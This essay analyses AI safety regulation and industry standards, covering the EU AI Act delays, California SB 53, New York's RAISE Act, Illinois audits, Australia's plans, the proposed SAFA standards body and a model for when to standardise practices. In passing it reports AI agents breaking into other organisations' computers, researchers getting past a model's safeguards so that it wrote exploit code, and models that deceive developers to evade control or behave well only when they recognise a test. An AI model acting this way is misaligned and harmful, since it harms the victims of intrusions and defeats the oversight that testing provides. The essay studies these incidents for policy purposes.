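The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must manage the risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Some of these requirements, such as risk management and technical records, resemble older product safety law. But for many of these uses, companies had no agreed way to measure accuracy or fairness, and the Act leaves most of the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

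These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission had proposed to start the rules once standards were available, and by these dates at the latest, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

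The original schedule was optimistic. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but 23 months is little time for a formal standards body to agree on AI standards. The committees also had to start while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so they could not be sure what the standards had to support.

The subject was also unfamiliar to standards bodies. They have long experience with electrical faults and machinery, whose dangers engineers can measure, but the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well. A precise standard for hiring software would have to set how much difference between groups is acceptable, and Roberts and Ziosi found that countries disagree on this.

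Existing international standards were less useful than they looked from their titles. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage its use of AI, while the Act covers the harm a particular product might cause. The European committees therefore had to write much of the material themselves, and most of their experts had other jobs. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure, partly by letting some standards skip a final vote. They still did not expect the main standards until towards the end of 2026, after the rules were due to apply.

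In early 2026, a small company that sold hiring software could pay lawyers and engineers to estimate what "appropriate" accuracy meant, at the risk that the eventual standard would require something else, or it could wait. The postponement rewarded companies that waited, which may make the next deadline less credible, as happened with California's quota for electric cars.

Rules set ahead of practice need not arrive late. The Code also went beyond practice, and its drafters finished it in about nine months. Their task was easier because the safety chapter covers only a handful of companies and consists mostly of procedures. The Commission had also appointed independent experts to write it, and they could hear objections without needing a consensus among national delegations. The high-risk standards ran late because they required consensus on a question where there was little agreement.

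The package that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers could set an early date partly because courts can apply the ban before a committee has agreed on measurement methods.

### What California and New York kept

American states started with a demanding bill and then moved closer to what companies already did. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. EU negotiators had not considered going that far, according to CSIS. California's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

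California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not require the developer to adopt any particular standard or practice. It makes the developer's own commitments enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

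This gives legal force to a practice many developers already adopted, without requiring the legislature to choose the safeguards. It also creates a version of the ratchet effect, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

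SB 53 does lead developers in one important respect by requiring them to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, before or without a public release. Only some already had rules for such use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act changed more before it passed. An early version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. All three provisions were dropped from the final version, although CSIS describes whistleblower protection as effective and cheap. The final act mostly follows SB 53, but has a stricter deadline for reporting incidents.

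The Hugging Face attack shows how much such details matter. If every rule had been in force and applied to the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July 2026 in New York, by 25 July under the EU Code and by 4 August in California. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California usually allows 15 days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before all three deadlines, so reports filed on those dates would have identified the attacker but could not have given the first warning.

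California might not have received a report at all. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside this definition, so a clearer definition would have mattered more than a shorter reporting deadline.

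The laws in both states also cover few companies. They apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to CSIS, estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put only three models above that level, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

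State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a different arrangement in California's SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have codified current practice or gone beyond it, and could have changed its standards without a new law. But developers able to choose their certifier would have had a reason to prefer a lenient one, so much would have depended on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers. Virginia and Connecticut have since passed laws based on independent verification, and the sponsors of a draft federal bill have borrowed the idea.

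### Do only the bills that mirror practice pass?

CSIS concluded that states had rejected the most demanding approaches while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". This conclusion fits SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE well, but Illinois less well.

In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside audits. California and New York had removed that requirement from their own bills. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but took it out before the final vote. Under the Illinois bill, auditors must write a report and identify any failure to comply, and they can face penalties if they neglect their duties.

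The audits may have survived because they do not start until 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to hire. They are also a smaller change than they first appear. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing how to convert the results into a probability of disaster. Anthropic had promised since 2024 to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it was following its own policy. Illinois required all large developers to do something like what the most careful company had promised, so it still codified practice, but it set a high standard.

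The Illinois example therefore narrows the finding but does not refute it. A legislature can go well beyond typical practice if it attaches the new duty to familiar ones and delays its start. The example does not show whether a legislature could go beyond every developer's practice.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the pattern. CSIS compared six state bills, and only four had reached an outcome by June 2026. One of those four, SB 1047, passed both houses and failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected partly that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security". That objection is not about the bill demanding more than companies already did.

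The comparison also ended before the public knew about that summer's incidents. In November 2026 Newsom recommended independent testing and a state power to shut down a model in an emergency, both close to provisions of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. These are still only recommendations, but they suggest that what a state will accept depends on recent events as well as current practice.

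CSIS suspects that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards its wording after it passed. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with duties similar to SB 53's and a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. If it passed in that form, states could not require more than these minimum duties, which are based on what developers did in 2025, and Illinois might not be able to start its audits in 2028.

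### Australia changes course

In December 2025, the Australian government dropped plans for ten mandatory AI guardrails, as Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. By July 2026, it had announced a set of national AI standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described this as a move from voluntary to mandatory standards, with legislation expected early in 2027.

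On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new regulator would enforce these standards against frontier developers. He was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website on 18 June, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. OpenAI did not tell the government until September and later apologised for its slow response. The government had already chosen mandatory standards in July, so the breach more likely shaped and strengthened the plan than caused it.

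Another law firm, Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish frameworks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and respond to updated standards. The EU's Code already contained a version of each duty, although Albanese called Australia a "first mover". The Australian government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident or how quickly developers must report one.

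Independent evaluation could go furthest beyond current practice. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee's final report proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. Developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of government AI institutes. This is sensible for a country with little frontier development, but it depends on foreign institutes having access that they often have to negotiate.

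The committee also wanted to stop regulators from using certain incident reports to penalise the company that filed them, though regulators could still penalise it based on their own investigations. This protection might help with the problem that the most candid developer can look the least safe. The government's November announcement does not mention the protection.

### What passes, what comes on time and what changes conduct

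| Rule | Mostly codifies | Goes further on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Frameworks at three companies | Nothing those three had not begun | At least 8 of 20 signatories without a framework a year earlier |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Frameworks, tests and safeguards | Forecasts, justified thresholds, outside evaluators | Regulator asking questions |
| EU high-risk rules | Risk management and records | Accuracy and fundamental rights | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
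| California SB 53 | Published frameworks | Reports on internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks | Faster incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published frameworks | Compulsory audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| Australia's plan | Frameworks and security | Access for evaluators | Legislation expected in 2027 |

Rules that codify existing practice have passed more easily, but governments helped bring that practice about. Thirteen of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had no published framework when they promised to write one, so the voluntary commitment went beyond what most of them were doing. A year and a half later, state legislators could treat frameworks as normal and make them compulsory. A survey of developers in early 2024 would have found too few frameworks to base such a law on.

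How promptly a rule took effect depended less on whether it led practice than on what had to exist before it could work. SB 53 required frameworks that companies could write by themselves, and it took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. The high-risk rules needed agreed measurements and were delayed by 16 months in most cases. Illinois falls in between, because its audits will need qualified people but no new scale for measuring danger.

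There is much less evidence that any of these rules has made developers safer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 had been in force for six months and OpenAI had signed the EU Code about a year earlier. Neither stopped the attack, although nobody knows how many other failures they prevented. Developers clearly publish more than they did, but the assessments that CSIS cites suggest that their risk management has not improved as much. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they have changed since the incidents, and their answers could provide better evidence if the EU can check them.

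## Plans for common standards agreed among the AI developers

While legislatures worked on their rules, the largest AI companies were planning common standards of their own. They got a practical reason to do so in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found software flaws and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. Restoring access took two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic said there were no rules or protocol to follow, TechCentral reported.

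A company that can suddenly lose its newest product may well prefer a published test, even a demanding one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed on what the rules should be. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and an American-led body that could set standards and limit access to dangerous systems. They disagreed mainly about who should hold that power, though their plans also put the steps in a different order.

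### Hassabis: voluntary tests first

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis argues that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is "probably only a few short years away". His plan proposes a central body, which he wanted running before the end of the year. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that polices them under government oversight.

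Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a proposed body whose board would be mostly independent technical experts, with some members from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. AI companies would provide most of its funding, because it would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

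At first, developers would voluntarily share each model for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could release a frontier model in the United States only after it passed them.

Running a voluntary stage before a compulsory one answers the main complaint about standards that lead practice, which is that nobody has tried what they require. The trial could show that testers can find dangers in 30 days, but it would leave out the hardest part, which is how a company would behave when a bad result could keep its model off the market. Volunteers could presumably still release a model that did badly. It would also matter who decided that the tests worked well enough to become compulsory, since the companies paying for the body might prefer the voluntary stage to continue.

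The plan is less demanding in other areas. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details, keep their internal security up to standard, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Many already do some of this, so these parts would mostly codify existing practice.

### Anthropic: legal duties first

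Anthropic had supported the state laws that require developers to describe their safety practices, but by June it no longer thought they were enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so quickly.

Developers would have to test their models for the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. They would publish a summary of the results and regular reports on their overall risk, and have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of both. They would also have to protect their whole development environment against theft by insiders and outsiders. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and penalties would rise for repeated violations.

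The duties would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending would have to comply.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the urgency by pointing out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. TechCentral reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to stop unsafe models.

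Anthropic's plan partly codifies what developers already do, but also goes further. It would keep the published safety frameworks that some state laws already require, and add published outside reviews and a government veto. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its own compliance, so it would have less to change than most of its rivals.

Both plans would phase in requirements. Anthropic would let legislators start with lighter rules and tighten them as models become more capable and evaluators more numerous. But Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only after they had worked, while Anthropic would create the legal duty first and develop the supply of qualified evaluators alongside it.

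### From pacing to a joint standards body

On 12 September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight summarises the proposal as three escalating steps. In the first, evaluators from organisations such as METR would work inside AI companies, with ongoing access similar to an employee's.

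This goes much further than the pre-release testing that some developers already allowed. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. If both companies keep their word, a later standard on embedded evaluators would codify what two developers already do, and the people drafting it could ask both companies what the evaluators found and what their access cost.

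Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

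Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called their proposed AI safety organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The most detailed account, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, is in Chinese and relays The Information's reporting from unnamed sources. SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.

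Making existing promises more precise could require some developers to do more than they do now. In Seoul, companies promised to hold back models whose risks they couldn't control, yet four of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had no conditions for halting development. A standard requiring such conditions would go beyond what those four companies do. But a vague promise can also be made precise in a way that is easy to meet. A commitment to "outside testing" could become a rule that gives testers five days with a chat window, or one that gives them 30 days with access to the model's internal workings.

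The working group had not decided SAFA's membership rules or whether SAFA would run tests itself. Some members doubted that the US government's AI institute had the resources to keep up with the testing that frontier models need.

### Why the government dropped out

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order won too little support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be true, since officials who disliked the order could cite Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government took further action.

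Without the government, SAFA lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. Nobody has to join SAFA, and Stan found that its sponsors had not said what enforcement powers it would have. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made a similar point about Hassabis's plan in TechCentral, arguing that bodies such as the Basel Committee worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

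The sponsors hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no reliable report that it had opened, so it can only be judged as a plan.

### What the autumn's declarations commit anyone to

AI companies also signed or helped to write three joint documents between September and December. None of them is a detailed standard.

The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories have set themselves a deadline for hiring the auditor. But until they share a standard, each auditor can check only whether a company follows its own controls, and a company with weak controls could get a clean report.

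The Paris call, from November, commits its signatories to "some" independent testing. It codifies what OpenAI and Anthropic already do and may go beyond what some other signatories do. "Some" testing is a low minimum, though, and the call relies on each signatory to keep its promise.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are the most general of the three. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those that helped develop the text. Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) reports that one of the ten principles describes prudence at the frontier as common sense, and another is that the technology should be safe, honest and transparent by design. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the document was not intended to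 prescribe a regulatory system. A developer could endorse all ten principles without changing any of its tests. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said it was up to engineers to turn them into responsible practice.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun some of that work. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, warns that AI has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that dangers now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work out better practices with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to make any of them compulsory. Hassabis proposes a similar sequence, but he also promises that a legal requirement will follow.

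### Will companies agree only to what suits them?

The sponsors of SAFA would write rules for themselves, and critics expect them to choose rules they can already meet. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. How serious this conflict of interest is depends on who votes on the rules and who has to comply with them.

Suppose the three most careful companies in the earlier example, which allow 10, 20 and 30 days of outside testing, form a standards body. The other two, which allow 0 and 5 days, stay out. Each member votes against any minimum longer than the time it already allows.

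| How the floor is set | Floor | Days each developer allows | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members must agree | 10 | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 13 |
| Two of the three must agree | 20 | 0, 5, 20, 20, 30 | 15 |
| An independent board decides for the members | 30 | 0, 5, 30, 30, 30 | 19 |
| A law binds all five | 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 22 |

If the members must agree unanimously, the common standard doesn't make any of them test for longer. Majority voting forces one member to improve. An independent board can be stricter, which is the best argument for the board that Hassabis wants, but a member that dislikes its decision can leave. The moderate law produces the highest average testing time because it covers the two developers that test least. But if those two are far behind in capability, a strict minimum for the three members might still protect people better.

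The example is probably too pessimistic about how companies vote. As the earlier model of two developers showed, rivals sometimes both gain from a joint rule that neither would follow alone. A company that allows only 10 days might vote for 30 if its competitors had to wait as well. It would be less willing if a competitor outside the body could use the time to catch up.

### Smaller companies and open models

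Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, which supports his claim that he objects to the rule-makers more than to testing.

Many compliance costs are no lower for smaller companies. If a programme of tests, audits and security staff costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company may dislike the rule, but it can absorb the expense more easily than a challenger can.

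Of the two main proposals, Hassabis's would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Anthropic's would set thresholds that exclude most small companies. A mid-sized company would get less help, because it could cross a threshold long before it had a staff the size of OpenAI's. Legislators could reduce this problem by making fees rise with revenue or by paying for some of the tests.

Exemptions don't resolve how common standards should treat developers that publish their model weights. These developers cannot withdraw the weights later, so testing before release matters more for their models than for a service the company can switch off. But a test designed around a company's own service may give credit for filters and monitoring that an open-weight developer cannot impose on its users. According to 李, SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers,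 but they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that companies with closed models would already have written the rules by then.

### When rivals agree with each other

In his call for coordination, Amodei asked the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson, who was giving his personal view and did not name Anthropic, thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes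 similar doubts in Congress and among smaller companies.

The companies may not need the antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had discussed safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former antitrust officials, most of whom think existing law already leaves room for genuine work on safety. There is a precedent in a 2014 policy statement, in which the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats.

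The statement covers things like the signs of an attack and the defences against it, but does not clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance, but its approval would not stop a private company from suing.

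Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their joint standards modest. They can share a test for dangerous biological knowledge at little legal risk. An agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model in their research would go further beyond current practice and carry a much greater legal risk. A legislature could remove most of that risk by making the wait a legal requirement, because the companies would then not need an agreement with one another.

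### Zuckerberg's and Huang's doubts

Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay and Anthropic's later one are fair examples of companies holding back without a joint rule, but neither shows that a company would accept a much longer delay while its rivals carried on.

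Huang objects to the warnings themselves. He called them "irresponsible" and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity was not grounded in science. But common standards don't depend on that idea. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a rule about isolating hacking tests would be worth having even if nothing worse ever happened. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to developers, who would buy them more slowly if they slowed down. Nvidia has nevertheless signed the White House accord and helped with the Dumfries House Principles, neither of which requires it to sell fewer chips.

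### Countries outside the agreement

Hassabis wants the tests to cover every frontier model, whatever country it comes from. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. If Congress made the tests compulsory, the government could bar an untested Chinese service from the US market. It would have much more trouble stopping people from downloading published weights. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, and released his company's latest model openly.

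Countries that use frontier models but don't build them would have little say either. The board Hassabis describes has no seats for foreign governments, so an organisation in Washington could decide which models an African country's hospitals and companies can use.

At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the joint Seoul commitments, but it was not among the twelve companies with a published framework in METR's comparison.

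## How to decide when to standardise a given practice

Hassabis proposes trying a practice before requiring it, while Anthropic proposes legislating first. Each approach could suit different practices. To choose between them for a given practice, a rule-maker has to compare the harm done while waiting for evidence with the harm of standardising a mistake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, companies and customers have built their plans around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his summary as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot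 be foreseen".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety rules, finds that the strength of the dilemma varies a good deal. Governments did well where a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process gives off a pollutant that chemists already understand. They had more trouble where the way of causing harm was also new. For example, scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer only after industry was using them on a large scale.

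Some AI risks are more familiar than others. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does a familiar kind of harm by a new means, but regulators have less experience to draw on when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he called the cost of correcting a mistake its "control cost", and that he favoured options with low fixed costs when nobody could know the control cost in advance. A decision tolerates error well if people discover the mistake quickly and it does little damage in the meantime.

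Safety standards can be as hard to correct as technologies. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and he also worked for the company that made the lead additive for petrol. Genus and Stirling note that his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that this limit was wrong. Few scientists challenged his view until the 1960s.

### Weighing action now against waiting

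A simple model shows how the speed of correction affects the decision. Suppose a regulator can require a safety practice now or wait for studies to show whether it works. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the practice works.
- *T* is the number of years until the evidence is in.
- *h* is the harm that the practice averts each year if it works.
- *c* is what the practice costs each year.
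- *d* is the harm each year from displacing something better, if the practice does not work.
- *R* is the number of years until the regulator withdraws a mistaken standard.

If the practice works, acting now gains *T* years of benefit that waiting would lose, worth *T* × (*h* − *c*). If it doesn't work, companies pay for nothing and the public loses the better alternative until the regulator withdraws the standard, which costs *R* × (*c* + *d*). On average, acting now is better when

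*p* × *T* × (*h* − *c*) > (1 − *p*) × *R* × (*c* + *d*).

With invented values of *h* = 10, *c* = 2, *d* = 3 and *T* = 2, a practice that works gains 2 × 8 = 16 from an early start. A mistake that lasts three years loses 3 × 5 = 15, so the regulator should act now if *p* is above 15/31, or about 0.48. If the regulator can withdraw a mistake after one year, the loss falls to 5 and the break-even chance to 5/21, or about 0.24. Quick revision therefore partly makes up for not knowing whether a practice works, because the regulator can act with about half as much confidence.

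The second case assumes that the regulator withdraws a mistaken standard after one year, although the studies take two. This is possible only if using the practice reveals its faults faster than studying it does. A promise to revise a standard quickly is therefore worth little if nobody will notice that it needs revising. If the mistake comes to light only when the studies finish, *R* equals *T*, the two cancel out, and the break-even chance is (*c* + *d*) / (*h* + *d*), or 0.38.

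The formula also has no term for how many developers already follow the practice. Suppose two of five equally important developers do. The standard then changes only the other three, so *h*, *c* and *d* each fall by two-fifths, to 6, 1.2 and 1.8. Less is at stake, but the break-even chance with *R* = 3 is still 0.48, so the choice between acting and waiting does not change. Current practice matters to the extent that the regulator can learn from it whether the practice works or what it costs.

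### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes that a practice works fully or not at all, that the yearly amounts are known and constant, and that the studies settle the question. It also assumes that the regulator acts as soon as the results arrive. It treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10, so someone who especially wants to avoid a permanent catastrophe would act at a lower *p* than the formula gives.

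It also leaves out the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that waiting makes a practice more expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 a year if developers design their products around it now, but 4 a year for the next ten years if they have to add it later. Waiting then costs a further 20 if the safeguard works, and with *R* = 3 the break-even chance falls from 0.48 to 0.29.

Evidence can also go out of date, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year study, and new agents could handle tasks 64 times as long at the end of the study as at the start.

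Nobody can look up *p*, and experts will disagree about it, but the formula can still show whether their disagreement matters. If one expert puts the chance at 0.6 and another at 0.8, and the break-even chance is 0.48, the regulator can act without deciding between them. If they say 0.3 and 0.6, their estimates fall on either side of the break-even chance, and it would be worth getting a better estimate or finding a design that makes a wrong decision less harmful.

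### Strict first, relaxed later

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume.

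The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting faced a clear case of Collingridge's dilemma. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could discover the real danger without experimenting and taking some risk. The participants decided to begin with more protection than might prove necessary. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that safeguards be "greater at the beginning" and change as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

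The conference statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. The scientists agreed to postpone some experiments, including those with genes for toxins. They called the assignment of experiments to risk levels interim and expected to move some to higher levels and others to lower ones.

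Laboratories could also earn lighter rules by developing safer methods. Some work with animal viruses required a moderate-risk laboratory, but could move to a low-risk one once researchers had bacteria and carrier DNA that were less able to survive outside the laboratory. This reversed the ratchet effect, in which developing a safer method leads to a stricter requirement.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the conference's principles into guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law partly because NIH could revise them more easily. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

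*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that by 1978 the rules had turned out to be stricter than necessary and included no procedure for changing them. A revised version, which took effect around the start of 1979, relaxed many of the rules and added a procedure. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before an advisory committee debated it in public, and the NIH director then decided. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of all studies used.

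In the formula, *R* was about two and a half years for the strictest rules. It might have been much longer if Congress had put the 1976 requirements into a statute. The guidelines were relaxed but not abolished. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed with a colleague to make them voluntary, but the following February the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

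Years of experiments without an accident were reasonable evidence that ordinary work with *E. coli* was safe, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the case as a probable success but accepts that researchers may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

AI regulators would find two parts of this harder to copy. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, but most frontier developers do not depend on public grants. And the people who wanted looser rules in 1978 were scientists who had to persuade a public committee, whereas AI companies would press for looser rules whether or not the evidence supported them. A strict standard should therefore state from the start the conditions for relaxing it.

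### Today's best as tomorrow's minimum

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency targets for products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials base each target on the most efficient product in the category and allow for likely progress. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet the target, on average across everything they sell in the category. If the target is 100 units of electricity, a company can sell 60 machines that use 110 if it also sells 40 that use 85.

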